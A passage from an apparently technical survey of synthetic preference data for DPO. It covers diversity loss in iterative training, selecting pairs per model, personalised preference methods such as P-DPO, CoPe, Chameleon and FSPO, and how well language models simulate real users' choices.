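where σ₀² is the starting variance of the model's responses. With β = 1 and σ₀² = 1, a third of the error remains after one round, a fifth after two and about 5% after ten. The variance shrinks by exactly the same factor, so the model ends up giving one answer every time. Loss of diversity is therefore part of the ideal solution in this model and doesn't require any mistake in the labels. The proof also assumes that the labels follow the true reward, that the data cover every possible response and that each round finds the exact minimum. With a biased scorer, the same mathematics would lead the model to the scorer's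 favourite answer.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes up to six rounds of DPO for a model that turns another model's internal activations into text. The first few rounds brought large gains, and later rounds brought smaller ones. Answers to different inputs stayed distinct, but repetition within each answer increased, so a validation set was used to decide which round to keep. Each input gave the answer something specific to match, which a model for open-ended writing doesn't have.

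A single pass of DPO can also reduce output diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked diversity across 15 tasks in two lines of models, Think and Instruct. The Think line lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, while the Instruct line lost most during DPO. The loss was greater in meaning than in wording. But DPO slightly increased the Think line's diversity on three mathematics and programming tasks, so the effect depends on the task and on how much diversity earlier training removed.

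*No Model Required* (2026) cites earlier supervised training experiments in which models trained repeatedly on generated text lost rare kinds of output. The loss grew with the share of synthetic data, which suggests that adding outside data could limit it. Creative tasks were the most vulnerable. The rates of loss may differ in DPO because those experiments trained models to imitate their own text, while DPO also trains the model away from rejected responses.

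In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, the reward model's scores for the top responses kept rising with more samples, while the win rates of models trained on highest-over-lowest pairs fell. A developer who tracked only those scores would have missed the decline. SynPO's slight fall on Arena-Hard after its fourth round is another reason to check each round with an independent measure. Kim, Bai and colleagues saw no sign that their model was exploiting the reward model, but they ran only two rounds.

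Fresh prompts, outside responses and new human labels address different parts of the problem. Fresh prompts reduce overfitting to a fixed set of tasks, but the scorer's bias remains. Outside responses can bring back answers that the model no longer writes. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, Zephyr did best when trained on outside responses in one round and its own in the next. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, though, switching to outside responses in the second round did worse than continuing with the model's own, so the timing matters. Human labels can reveal a scorer's bias, but people need to label a new sample each round because both the model's responses and the scorer's mistakes may have changed.

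*DRIFT* (2025) notes that the chosen and rejected responses in self-training loops can become too similar to give a useful signal. It takes rejected responses from conversations in which real users were dissatisfied, and samples new chosen responses from the current model. This keeps the two responses different and ties the rejected one to actual complaints. However, the responses come from different sources, so style can again become a shortcut feature.

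### The same pair can help one model and harm another

Besides sampling new responses, developers can fit the pairs to a model by selecting from existing ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a pair's value depends on the model being trained, so using a single filter for all models will lead to mistakes.

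Influence estimates how much training on one preference pair would help with other pairs. It is the dot product of the pair's gradient with the average gradient over a validation set. A positive value means a training step on the pair should lower the validation loss. Because gradients depend on the model's weights, a pair's influence can differ between models and change as a model trains.

Zhang and colleagues computed the influence of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs on two small models and divided the pairs into three equal groups. They then continued training on each group:

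- Pairs with low influence raised the loss on separate test pairs and made the models favour the wrong responses.
- Pairs with high influence first lowered the test loss and then raised it, which suggests overfitting.
- Pairs with medium influence lowered the test loss steadily.

The middle group was therefore the most useful, much as moderately bad rejected responses were in Xiao and colleagues' experiment.

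Computing influence is slow. It took about ten hours for 5,000 pairs and a model of 1 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two quantities that need no gradients and took about five minutes:

- **Loss difference** is a pair's DPO loss under the current model minus its loss under a copy trained on the validation set.
- **Implicit reward margin** is another name for the scaled margin in the DPO loss.

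LossDiff-IRM first trains the model briefly on all the training pairs, then keeps the pairs that fall in the middle range on both quantities and retrains on those. The table gives each model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval against its supervised version, with a language model as the judge. The random and reward-model filters kept the same share of pairs as LossDiff-IRM.

| Model | Share kept | All pairs | Random | Reward-model filter | LossDiff-IRM |
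|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 78.41 | 75.93 | 83.76 | 87.08 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64% | 63.85 | 64.12 | 69.35 | 71.52 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 64% | 67.05 | 64.03 | 70.91 | 76.03 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 52% | 66.17 | 68.16 | 70.83 | 76.43 |
| Pythia 410M | 56% | 73.51 | 76.62 | 80.64 | 85.16 |

Training on the pairs LossDiff-IRM selected beat training on all the pairs by 8 to 12 points for every model. Llama won 87.08% of comparisons when trained on the selected pairs and 61.15% when trained only on the pairs LossDiff-IRM dropped.

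The selected sets also overlapped more between models from the same family than between models from different families, which supports the claim that a pair's value depends on the model being trained. A more direct test would train one model on the pairs selected for another. The validation set also came from UltraFeedback, so the method tends to select pairs that agree with GPT-4's general preferences. It can remove GPT-4's isolated mistakes but would tend to keep its consistent biases.

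Zhang and colleagues also compared LossDiff-IRM, their method for selecting existing pairs, with RS-DPO, which samples new responses from the model itself. For Llama 3.1 8B, LossDiff-IRM scored higher on all four benchmarks. For Qwen3 8B, RS-DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval (74.07 to 71.52) and Vicuna-Bench (71.90 to 67.19), while LossDiff-IRM scored higher on UltraFeedback's test prompts and Arena-Hard. A developer with a large existing dataset may therefore get much of the benefit of on-policy pairs by choosing which pairs to keep for each model.

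## Making preference pairs for one person

In earlier sections, we assumed that one response to a prompt is better than another regardless of who asks. For a model that adapts to its user, the better response is the one that user would prefer. A landlord who asks how to bleed a radiator and has done it dozens of times may want only a reminder to check the boiler pressure, while a first-time tenant who asks the same question needs every step. They can honestly prefer different answers from the same pair, and an AI judge that knows nothing about either of them can then match only one person's preference.

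### When honest labels disagree

Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and a model starts out writing each kind half the time. If people label pairs by their own taste, the odds in favour of short answers are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. DPO raises these odds to the power 1/β, which gives the following shares of short answers after ideal training:

| Source of labels | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
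|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's own choice | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| Judge that reports the majority view 90% of the time | 90% | 99% | almost 100% |
| Judge that always reports the majority view | towards 100% | towards 100% | towards 100% |

Everyone in the first row labelled correctly, yet at β = 0.1 the model gives the minority what they want only about 2% of the time. Pooled human labels therefore cause this problem even without synthetic data. A judge that always reports the majority view makes it worse by removing the evidence of disagreement. Its labels look consistent, but they train the model towards the opposite of what 40% of its users want.

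Changing β does not solve the problem. At β = 1 the model matches a random user's taste 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and at β = 0.1 about 60% of the time, because it nearly always gives the response the majority prefers. No model that treats all users alike can do better than 60% here.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. When many people compare the same two responses, the best-fitting reward predicts that each user will pick a response as often as the whole group did. They call this majority voting, although the reward itself preserves the 60–40 split, which becomes near-unanimity only when β is small. They also prove that the pooled rate is further from the minority's preference than from the majority's, and that its distance from the minority's preference grows as the majority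 gets larger. In the example, the pooled 60% is 40 points from the majority's preference and 60 points from the minority's.

### Learning who is asking

Their method, P-DPO, gives each user a set of learned numbers that the model reads before the prompt. These numbers combine a generic part, which all users share, with a personal offset. Every pair then contributes twice to the loss:

loss = α × (DPO loss with the user's own numbers) + (1 − α) × (DPO loss with the generic numbers)

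Two users can now label the same pair in opposite ways without their labels cancelling out. A new user gets the generic numbers, so the model treats that user much as a model trained with ordinary DPO would.

Li and colleagues first tested this on conflicting preferences they controlled. They took ten annotators from a dataset of Reddit summaries and replaced their labels with a rule, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. After training, the model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the other three. Li and colleagues count this as the correct result, since a rule that always favours the shorter text ranks an empty one highest. But real readers who like short summaries do not want empty ones. As in the bold-heading experiment, the pairs showed the model which way to change its output but not how far to go.

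In another test, GPT-4 labelled pairs according to six preference profiles, such as a preference for concise answers. Each profile is a synthetic user, a described or simulated person whose preferences a model acts out. P-DPO never saw the profiles and had to infer them from the labels. It won 91% of comparisons against ordinary DPO and 70% against a model that had the profile in its prompt. Its win rate against the prompted model was 90% for the profile that wanted concise answers but only 48% for the opposite profile. GPT-4 also judged the comparisons, so these figures measure how well P-DPO recovered GPT-4's interpretation of each profile.

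The last test used PRISM, a dataset of conversations and ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. On 76 responses for 20 users, versions of P-DPO won 62 to 66% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, with ties counted as wins for both sides. Both models could read what the users had written about themselves, so the learned numbers seem to add information missing from those descriptions. People provided the labels, but GPT-4o played the users in the evaluation. *PRISM-X* (2026) goes back to 530 of the original participants and asks them to compare the models.

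### The missing rejected response

P-DPO needs comparisons from every user, and few people outside a research project supply them. People usually leave only text they wrote themselves, such as reviews, posts or headlines. This text contains hundreds of examples that could serve as chosen responses but almost never a rejected one. Recommendation services have a similar gap. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes explicit negative feedback as sparse and uses a group of AI judges to infer which items a user would reject.

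A developer could use another user's writing as the rejected response, but this raises practical and privacy problems. Generating the rejected response avoids these problems and keeps the prompt the same for both responses, which is hard to do with other people's writing unless they wrote about the same thing. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) compares the two options on book reviews.

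The model that writes the rejected responses determines what DPO treats as personal. For example, suppose a reviewer ends 60% of her film reviews with a letter grade and makes a spelling mistake in 50% of them. Other reviewers give a letter grade in 6% of reviews but make just as many spelling mistakes. A standard chat model gives a grade in 1% of its reviews and makes a spelling mistake in 2%. By Pan and colleagues' theorem, DPO at β = 1 multiplies the odds of each habit as follows:

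| Source of rejected reviews | Letter grade | Spelling mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chat model | about 150 | about 50 |
| Model that writes like other reviewers | about 24 | 1 |

When the reviewer's text is paired with output from the standard model, DPO mostly trains the model to write like a person who reviews films. If the paired output comes from a model that already writes like other reviewers, their shared habits cancel out and the letter grade remains. The human text is authentic, but these pairs have the same mismatch of sources that caused the problems described in earlier sections.

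### The user's own text against a generated one

Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, use the better kind of contrast. Their method, CoPe, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model on other users' texts, so that it learns the task. This is the task-adapted model.
2. Fine-tune a small add-on to that model on one user's texts, which gives a user model.
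3. For each text in the user's history, sample three responses to the same prompt from the task-adapted model.
4. Score the samples by their implicit user reward and take the lowest as the rejected response. The user's real text is the chosen one.
5. Train the user model on these pairs with DPO.

The implicit user reward is

log π_user(y|x) − log π_task(y|x)

where π_user is the user model and π_task is the task-adapted model. It is low for text that became less likely when the model learned to imitate this user. DICE uses the same kind of score to pick both responses, while CoPe uses it only for the rejected one. The chosen response is therefore always something the user really wrote, even if the score is unreliable.

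CoPe uses the reward again when it generates text. At each step, it considers only tokens to which the user model assigns a reasonably high probability, then picks the one with the highest user reward, giving the task-adapted model a reduced weight. This decoding method is separate from the preference pairs and accounts for part of the improvement.

Bu and colleagues tested CoPe with Mistral 7B on the 100 users with the longest histories, who had between 260 and 1,300 texts on average, depending on the task. ROUGE-L measures how much of the user's real text the output reproduces in the same order:

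| Task | Task-adapted model | After fine-tuning on the user | CoPe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.239 |
| Product reviews | 0.122 | 0.134 | 0.146 |
| Reddit posts | 0.107 | 0.112 | 0.120 |
| News headlines | 0.179 | 0.182 | 0.184 |
| Titles of papers | 0.456 | 0.454 | 0.461 |

CoPe scored highest on all five tasks, with an average gain of 5.67% over fine-tuning on the user's data alone. For abstracts, Bu and colleagues also tested its two parts separately. DPO on the synthetic pairs alone raised the score from 0.218 to 0.230, the generation step alone raised it to 0.232, and both together raised it to 0.239. The synthetic pairs helped, but changing only how the model generates text gave a similar gain.

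On headlines, DPO alone added just 0.001, possibly because the pairs were too easy. The loss, as Bu and colleagues write it, measures change from the task-adapted model, and fine-tuning has already moved the user model towards the user's texts. The rejected response is also the sample with the lowest reward, so the margin is probably positive before DPO begins. They set β = 3 for headlines, so a difference of only 1 in log-probability gives a scaled margin of 3 and cuts the pair's weight to about 0.05.

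In one published example, the user's real headline ends with "(PHOTOS)". CoPe's headline does too, but the one from fine-tuning alone does not. CoPe may be learning the writer's habit or the website's house style, and the pairs and ROUGE-L can't be used to tell which.

A person's writing is also weak evidence of what they like to read. Someone who writes hurried, badly spelled messages may still want careful answers from an assistant. The style they write in and the style they want do match when the assistant drafts reviews in their name.

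### Leaving the person out of the prompt

Other methods make the rejected response by hiding information about the person. *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) uses real replies from a dialogue dataset as the chosen responses. A model trained on the same task generates the rejected replies from the conversation without the description of the speaker. If the description mentions two dogs, the chosen reply might bring them up, but the rejected one could do so only by chance. A person wrote the chosen reply and a model wrote the rejected one, so the sources are mismatched here too.

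*CARD* (2026) narrows the contrast by grouping similar users. It trains an add-on for each group and uses that add-on's output as the rejected response to the user's real text. Habits common to the group should cancel out, leaving what distinguishes this user from the rest of the group. *CARD* argues that the two texts have the same content because they answer the same prompt, and so differ only in style. This is too strong, since two reviews of the same product can praise different things. Unlike CoPe, *CARD* uses the pairs to train separate personalisation components and leaves the language model frozen.

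Models that reason before answering create another difficulty. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) trains a model to talk like a particular fictional character. The developers generate the rejected responses with the same model, after removing the character's characteristic vocabulary from the prompt. These responses have the right content but a bland style. However, their written reasoning also differs from that of the chosen responses, and DPO could learn to separate the two by the reasoning without improving the final wording. The developers therefore copied the reasoning from each chosen response into the rejected one, so that only the wording of the answer can widen the margin.

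### Generating both responses from a description

When a user has left only a few texts, a model can guess what the person is like and generate both sides of the pair. Chameleon, the method in *Personalize Your LLM: Fake it then Align it* (Zhang, Adila and colleagues, 2025), selects up to ten representative items from the user's history and prompts a model to write two descriptions, one of the user's tastes and one of a neutral way of answering. The model then answers each prompt once under each description, and the developers discard any pair in which the two answers are identical.

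DPO could train on these as ordinary preference pairs, but Chameleon uses them to find directions in the model's internal activations that correspond to the personal and the neutral answers. As the model generates text, Chameleon doubles each activation's component along the personal direction, for example from 2 to 4, and then sets the component along the neutral direction to 0. The weights stay the same, so adding a new user takes almost no compute.

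The table gives results for Mistral 7B on three tasks from LaMP, a benchmark of personalised text tasks. ALOE is an earlier method based on supervised fine-tuning.

| Task | Original model | ALOE | Chameleon | Chameleon, users without history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tags, accuracy | 0.198 | 0.307 | 0.396 | 0.363 |
| Product ratings, average error (lower is better) | 0.497 | 0.423 | 0.407 | 0.442 |
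| Rewritten tweets, ROUGE-L | 0.295 | 0.313 | 0.334 | 0.331 |

For the last column, Zhang and colleagues pooled the pairs of 100 users and applied the resulting edit to other people. They present the result as generalisation to new users, which is useful for a service with many newcomers, but it also casts doubt on how personal the method is. People without any history got between 61% and 92% of the full gain over the original model's score, depending on the task. The comparison is rough because the users differ, but much of the benefit seems to come from what all users of a task share, such as the form of a good movie tag.

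Results also improved as Zhang and colleagues pooled more users, from 1 to 100. A single user's few pairs probably give a noisy estimate of the direction, and averaging over many people reduces the noise but loses individual differences. More history per user helped only up to a point, which the researchers suspect is because long histories include outdated or unrelated items.

Zhang and colleagues compared Chameleon with DPO only under a fixed time limit. Chameleon gave steady gains, while DPO and ALOE performed poorly with the few examples they could process in that time. The result supports using Chameleon for instant personalisation, but it doesn't show which method would do better with hours of training.

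Because one model writes both answers, these pairs avoid the contrast between human and machine text that affects CoPe. But the chosen answer is only as good as the model's description of the user. If the model describes someone as "funny" based on three jokes in their history, every chosen response will be a joke. Zhang and colleagues name this dependence on the base model as a key limitation.

### A million comparisons from synthetic users

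*FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) trains one shared model to adapt to a person after seeing a few of that person's choices. A new service has no history of its users' choices, so the paper used synthetic users as well as synthetic preference pairs.

They generated 1.378 million examples in three areas. In the first, synthetic users wanted reviews that were positive or negative, and concise or wordy. In the second, they wanted explanations suited to their education. The third, called Roleplay, covered everyday questions such as what to cook, with 1,500 synthetic users built from combinations of age, location and gender.

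For Roleplay, a model listed different points of view on a question, and several models then wrote answers from those points of view. An AI judge read a description of a user and picked the answer this user would prefer. It judged each pair in both orders, and Singh and colleagues dropped the pairs where its verdict changed.

Many descriptions did not show which answer the person would prefer. If a profile does not mention food, for example, the judge has no basis for choosing between a vegan recipe and a steakhouse, and its choice might change from one time to the next. In such cases, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a detail to the description that would justify the same choice again. Singh and colleagues argue that this reduces stereotypes, because the tastes of, say, a 56-year-old Swiss analyst are picked at random rather than based on the model's assumptions. It can also produce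 combinations of tastes that few real people have.

In training, each prompt contains several of a user's earlier choices, followed by a new question. Llama 3.2 3B first imitates the preferred answers and then trains with IPO, the variant of DPO that aims at a fixed margin. Its loss on a pair is

(h − 1/(2β))²

where h is the change in the chosen response's log-probability minus the change in the rejected one's, both measured from the reference model. Singh and colleagues recommend β = 0.005, which sets the target for h at 100. Once a pair reaches it, going further raises the loss. In another version, the model writes a description of the user from the choices before it answers.

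The reported win rate of 87% with synthetic users is an average against the original Llama model, which knew nothing about the user. GPT-4o judged the comparisons with the user's description in its prompt. The Roleplay results include more informative comparisons:

| Model | Win rate against the original Llama |
|---|---|
| Original model with the user's choices in the prompt | 63.2% |
| IPO on pooled pairs, no user information | 72.4% |
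| FSPO with DPO as the loss | 81.3% |
| FSPO with IPO as the loss | 82.6% |
| FSPO with IPO, describing the user first | 90.3% |
| Original model with the true description in the prompt | 90.9% |

Ordinary IPO won 72.4% of comparisons without adapting to anyone. Much of FSPO's advantage over the original model therefore comes from preference training on the synthetic pairs, and adapting to the user adds roughly ten points. FSPO won 82.6% with eight of the user's choices in the prompt, but only 72.1% with four, no better than ordinary IPO.

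When the model wrote a description of the user first, it performed almost as well as a model given the true description. The written description cannot have captured everything in the true one, because eight choices between two answers can distinguish at most 256 kinds of user. In one published example, the true user is a travel blogger who likes spontaneous adventures. The model described a nature lover who values human connection, and suggested volunteering in community gardens. That fits the blogger's general outlook but misses her main interests.

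### From synthetic users to real people

Singh and colleagues then tested the Roleplay model on 50 people. The participants first chose between pairs of answers, and the model used these choices as its examples. On 11 new questions, they preferred FSPO's answer over the original model's 68.2% of the time, and over the answer from a model given supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset 72.3% of the time. The reported 70% summarises these two figures.

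This is direct evidence that a model trained on synthetic users can please real users. The researchers controlled for obvious shortcuts by keeping the answers similar in length, removing special formatting and matching the number of viewpoints. A significance test gave a very small p-value, but it treated all comparisons as independent even though each person made several.

However, neither baseline had preference training on the synthetic pairs. Pooled IPO used no personal information and still beat the original model in the synthetic test, so it might have beaten it with people too. The study therefore cannot separate the benefit of adapting to each participant from the benefit of preference training on those pairs. A comparison with pooled IPO would have separated the two, as would showing participants some answers from the model after it had been adapted to someone else.

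Singh and colleagues also trained FSPO on PRISM. The model predicted held-out choices correctly 82.8% of the time, compared with 61.7% for pooled IPO. This is good evidence that showing the model a user's earlier choices helps, but we can't learn much from it about synthetic pairs, because PRISM's labels come from people.

### Diversity and consistency

FSPO's synthetic answers and users must be varied enough to cover real people, and each user must choose consistently enough for the model to learn a pattern.

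To check diversity, Singh and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 100 questions and measured how similar they were in meaning. Sampling from one model at an ordinary level of randomness gave a similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical. Asking for different viewpoints lowered it to 0.78, and also using several models lowered it to 0.71. Changing the randomness alone had little effect, since a much lower setting gave 0.96.

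To measure consistency, they had GPT-4o label the same pair ten times for the same user and calculated the entropy of its choices, which is 0 when it always chooses the same answer and 0.69 when it chooses at random. Adding details to the descriptions reduced the entropy from 0.64 to 0.13, which is about the same as going from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split.

Both tests confirm that the procedure changed the data as intended, but neither measures the effect on the trained model. Singh and colleagues call the two properties crucial for transfer to real users, yet they report no run that removes one of them and compares win rates. When they varied the amount of data, the win rate was 70.1% with 10% of the pairs, 69.5% with 25%, 78.3% with 50% and 82.6% with the full set. More data helped, but the gain could come from its quantity as much as its diversity.

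A synthetic user with an entropy of 0.13 almost always gives the same answer, while real people change their minds and often have no strong preference. The developers also regenerated data when synthetic users disagreed with each other too much, so that the model could apply what it learned from one user to the next. Both the consistency and the regeneration make the training problem easier than the one the model will face in use.

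### Newer synthetic users

*Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) generates whole conversations between an assistant and synthetic users with set profiles, including noisy messages like those real people write. Human annotators rate how well a message fits the profile and how plausible the noise is, and judge whether the user would probably continue with a question or correction. These checks can catch a simulated user who acts out of character, but they cannot show that a real person with the same profile would behave the same way, because the annotators are also guessing from the profile.

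*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) uses models for nearly every part of a tutoring benchmark. One GPT model wrote the questions, another wrote the tutors' answers, and a third played the students and chose between the answers. Language models also drafted the student profiles, which the researchers edited. This makes it easy to test how quickly a system learns what each student likes. But the three models come from the same developer, and AI judges often favour text from their own model family. A preference shared by all the simulated students may therefore come from the model that plays them.

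## How synthetic pairs affect personalisation quality

Most methods that learn from a person's own writing still have to generate the rejected response. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* measures how this affects the model's writing. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on texts from 50 users with long histories, then trained it further with DPO on several kinds of preference pair. A single model served all the users, with each user's earlier texts supplied in the prompt.

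The table gives ROUGE-1, which counts the words the model's output shares with the user's real text. OPPU fine-tunes a separate add-on for each user. The last two rows are the researchers' own methods.

| Training | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| OPPU | 0.375 | 0.460 | 0.227 | 0.339 |
| DPO, user's text over a base-model sample | 0.249 | 0.327 | 0.164 | 0.332 |
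| CoPe's pairs, simplified | 0.236 | 0.392 | 0.112 | 0.341 |
| DICE's pairs, simplified | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.196 | 0.339 |
| Utility gap | 0.448 | 0.496 | 0.251 | 0.383 |
| Error-gated utility gap | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

Plain DPO made the model worse on three of the four tasks, and on abstracts it cut the score by about a third. It hurt general quality as well as personal style. When GPT-5 graded five sample abstracts for general quality, the fine-tuned model averaged 7.2 out of 10 and the DPO model averaged 2.8. One of the DPO abstracts, for a paper on computer vision, is a string of loosely connected jargon. On book reviews, however, DPO with the same kind of pair did better than fine-tuning alone.

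### Personalization divergence and the selection rule

In the failure the researchers call "personalization divergence", the DPO loss keeps improving while the output gets further from what the user wants. They attribute this to the direction of the training step, which may not serve the user.

Their selection rule comes from comparing two directions. Let q₊ and q₋ be the value of the chosen and rejected responses to the user, and let g₊ and g₋ be the changes to the weights that would make each response more probable. If z is the scaled margin, then

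direction that raises the user's expected value ≈ q₊g₊ + q₋g₋

direction of the DPO step = β · σ(−z) · (g₊ − g₋)

The dot product of the two directions estimates how much the DPO step helps the user. If g₊ and g₋ are perpendicular and have the same squared length C, it simplifies to

gain ≈ C · β · σ(−z) · (q₊ − q₋)

The rule therefore picks the pair with the largest σ(−z)(q₊ − q₋). If one pair has values q₊ = 0.45 and q₋ = 0.25 and a margin z = 0, its score is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. If another has q₊ = 0.50, q₋ = 0.22 and z = 2, its score is 0.12 × 0.28 = 0.03. The rule picks the first pair because the model already orders the second correctly. This is the error-gated version, which estimates z from an earlier or auxiliary model. The simpler utility-gap version omits σ(−z) and picks the pair with the largest difference in value.

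In the experiments, the model wrote ten responses to each training prompt, and each response's value was its ROUGE score against the user's real text. Both responses in each pair were therefore synthetic, and the user's text determined only the label.

The gradients don't have to be perpendicular. If they have equal lengths, the gain is proportional to q₊ − q₋ at any angle, as long as the two gradients are not identical. Unequal lengths are a bigger problem. For example, with perpendicular gradients, q₊ = 0.45, q₋ = 0.25, and squared lengths of 1 and 2, the estimate has the sign of 0.45 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = −0.05, so the step would seem to hurt the user even though the label is right. The paper reports no measurements of the gradients, so its scores support the rule but not the explanation of why it works.

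The difference in value also cannot explain why plain DPO failed. The user's text matches itself perfectly, so its ROUGE score is 1. Pairing it with a sample that scores 0.25 gives a difference of 0.75, far more than two samples from the same model would usually give. If the user's text were a candidate, the utility-gap rule would rank this pair among the best.

A mismatch between the sources of the two responses is a more likely cause. DICE also takes both responses from the model, but it labels them by implicit reward, without comparing them with the user's text. It still closed 84% of the gap between plain DPO and the error-gated method on abstracts, and 80% on product reviews. It closed only 32% on headlines and 14% on book reviews, so closeness to the user's text seems to matter more there.

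### Learning authorship instead of taste

Pan and colleagues' theorem suggests what DPO might learn when a user's text is chosen and a model's text is rejected. The quantity that takes the place of the reward splits into two parts:

log(π_user / π_model) = log(π_user / π_people) + log(π_people / π_model)

The first part is how this user differs from other people, and the second is how people differ from the model. In the earlier film reviewer example, the push towards letter grades came mostly from the first part, and the push towards spelling mistakes came entirely from the second.

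Every user's pairs push the model towards human writing in general, while their individual tastes pull it in different directions. The general push could therefore be especially strong in a model that 50 users share. This is an inference from the theorem, and the experiment did not test it. A direct test would train on one user's pairs and check whether the output moves as far towards other users' writing as towards that user's own.

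CoPe's rejected responses come from a model that already imitates users' texts, which should make the second part smaller. Its low scores in the table above are probably due more to the simplified version tested than to the method itself. The researchers left out its per-user training because of the compute required. When they gave each user a separate add-on in a further experiment, the score for CoPe's pairs on abstracts rose from 0.236 to 0.370, close to OPPU's 0.375. The error-gated pairs reached 0.391 in the same setup, a much smaller advantage than in the main comparison.

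### Real and generated rejected responses compared

The researchers also used the book-review data to compare generated rejected responses with real reviews by other users. The table gives scores with other users' reviews first, then with generated text. METEOR also measures overlap with the user's real text, but it recognises related word forms and gives more weight to how much of the real text the output covers.

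| Method | ROUGE-1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.360 → 0.332 | 0.323 → 0.314 |
| CoPe | 0.333 → 0.341 | 0.273 → 0.311 |
| DICE | 0.302 → 0.339 | 0.245 → 0.242 |
| Utility gap | 0.377 → 0.383 | 0.339 → 0.301 |
| Error-gated utility gap | 0.375 → 0.386 | 0.344 → 0.299 |

*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* concludes that generated responses can be effective substitutes for real ones, but the evidence is more mixed. For three of the methods, ROUGE-1 rose with generated text while METEOR fell.

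Plain DPO gives the clearest comparison because its chosen response is always the user's own text, so only the rejected response changes. It did better with other users' real reviews as the rejected responses, both on the two measures in the table and on ROUGE-L. We would expect this if another person's review cancels out the habits that people share. DICE and the two utility-gap methods normally take both responses from the model's samples, and the paper does not explain how other users' reviews fit into their pairs.

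Small differences are hard to trust because the scores for the baseline, OPPU, are inconsistent. OPPU learns only from users' own texts and needs no rejected responses, so its score should be the same in both comparisons. But its ROUGE-1 score on book reviews is 0.339 in the main comparison and 0.365 in this one. The gap of 0.027 is almost as large as plain DPO's drop of 0.028, and larger than every other change in ROUGE-1 except DICE's. The other methods' scores with generated text are identical in both comparisons, so a full rerun of the experiment would not explain the discrepancy.

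This evidence also comes from only one dataset, and the paper does not report whether the other users had reviewed the same books. If they had not, DPO training could distinguish the two reviews by subject.

Word overlap is a weak measure of personal taste. One test abstract was about how personality affects people's product ratings. The fine-tuned model wrote about software diagrams, while the utility-gap model wrote about personality and ratings. The utility-gap model's abstract shares more words with the real one mainly because it has the right subject. The utility-gap methods also used ROUGE to choose their training pairs, so evaluating the results with ROUGE favoured them.

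### Simulating an audience

Developers who lack a user's own text or choices often ask a model to act as the user. The studies in this part and the next two test how well models do that. None of them trains a model with DPO, so they are only indirect evidence about preference pairs. But if a model misjudges what someone would choose, a pair built on its answer will have the wrong label.

Many simulated users are only loosely connected to real ones. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) reviewed 63 papers that used synthetic personas. Only 35% discussed whether the personas were representative, and 43% targeted the general population instead of a particular group.

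Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, compared simulated choices with those of 2,073 people. In 29 preference tests on UXtweak, a design research platform, the people had picked their favourite among alternative designs for apps, websites and other products. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 the same designs and asked it to answer as the participants. In the main setup, each prompt described the whole audience, including its mix of ages, education and personality types, and the model produced a batch of answers.

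GPT-4.1 and the real participants had the same favourite in 53% of the 78 tasks. The simulated groups picked about 2.6 different designs per task on average, so random guessing might have matched the favourite roughly 40% of the time. The simulated distribution of choices differed significantly from the real participants' in 44% of tasks, and in 46% without the detailed description, so the added detail made almost no difference.

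Simulating one person at a time gave much worse results, with significant differences in 91% of tasks. The model tended to give the same answer whichever person it was simulating. On a scale from 0, where everyone picks the same design, to 1, where the votes are evenly spread, real participants scored 0.86 and the individually simulated ones 0.28.

This is a concern for datasets such as FSPO's, in which a model makes choices for one synthetic user at a time. FSPO's developers added random choices, which make the answers more varied but no closer to those of real people who fit that user's description.

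GPT-5.2 named the real favourite in 65% of tasks. Kuric and colleagues treat its improvement over GPT-4.1 as no real change because it was not statistically significant. But with only 78 tasks, the study could easily miss a real gain of 12 points. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, which supplied the data. Their results also concern groups of people looking at visual designs, and simulating one person's choice between two written answers may be easier or harder.

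The model's explanations also differed from people's. They often contained praise for general qualities such as clarity, and sometimes for a button that was identical in every design. Human participants sometimes said they disliked all the options, but the model's explanations never included this. If a synthetic user had the same tendency, its preference pairs would not show when neither response deserved to be chosen.

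### Inferring a person from their choices

Models do better when they learn from choices the user actually made. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that usually needs only 5 to 15 comparisons from each user. A model guesses why the user preferred one response, and the method keeps an explanation only if it led the model to predict the right choice. The method then tests sets of these explanations on other choices by the same user, turns the best set into a short description of the person, and selects the most informative comparisons to go with it.

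Participants in PRISM had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model. Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each inferred description was a strong match for that statement. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote the descriptions, GPT-4o-mini judged 56.1% to be a strong match for the right person's statement and 46 to 47% for a randomly chosen person's. The difference was statistically significant only for this largest model. This is evidence that a model can learn something about a particular person, but the descriptions must be quite generic if nearly half of them also fit someone else.

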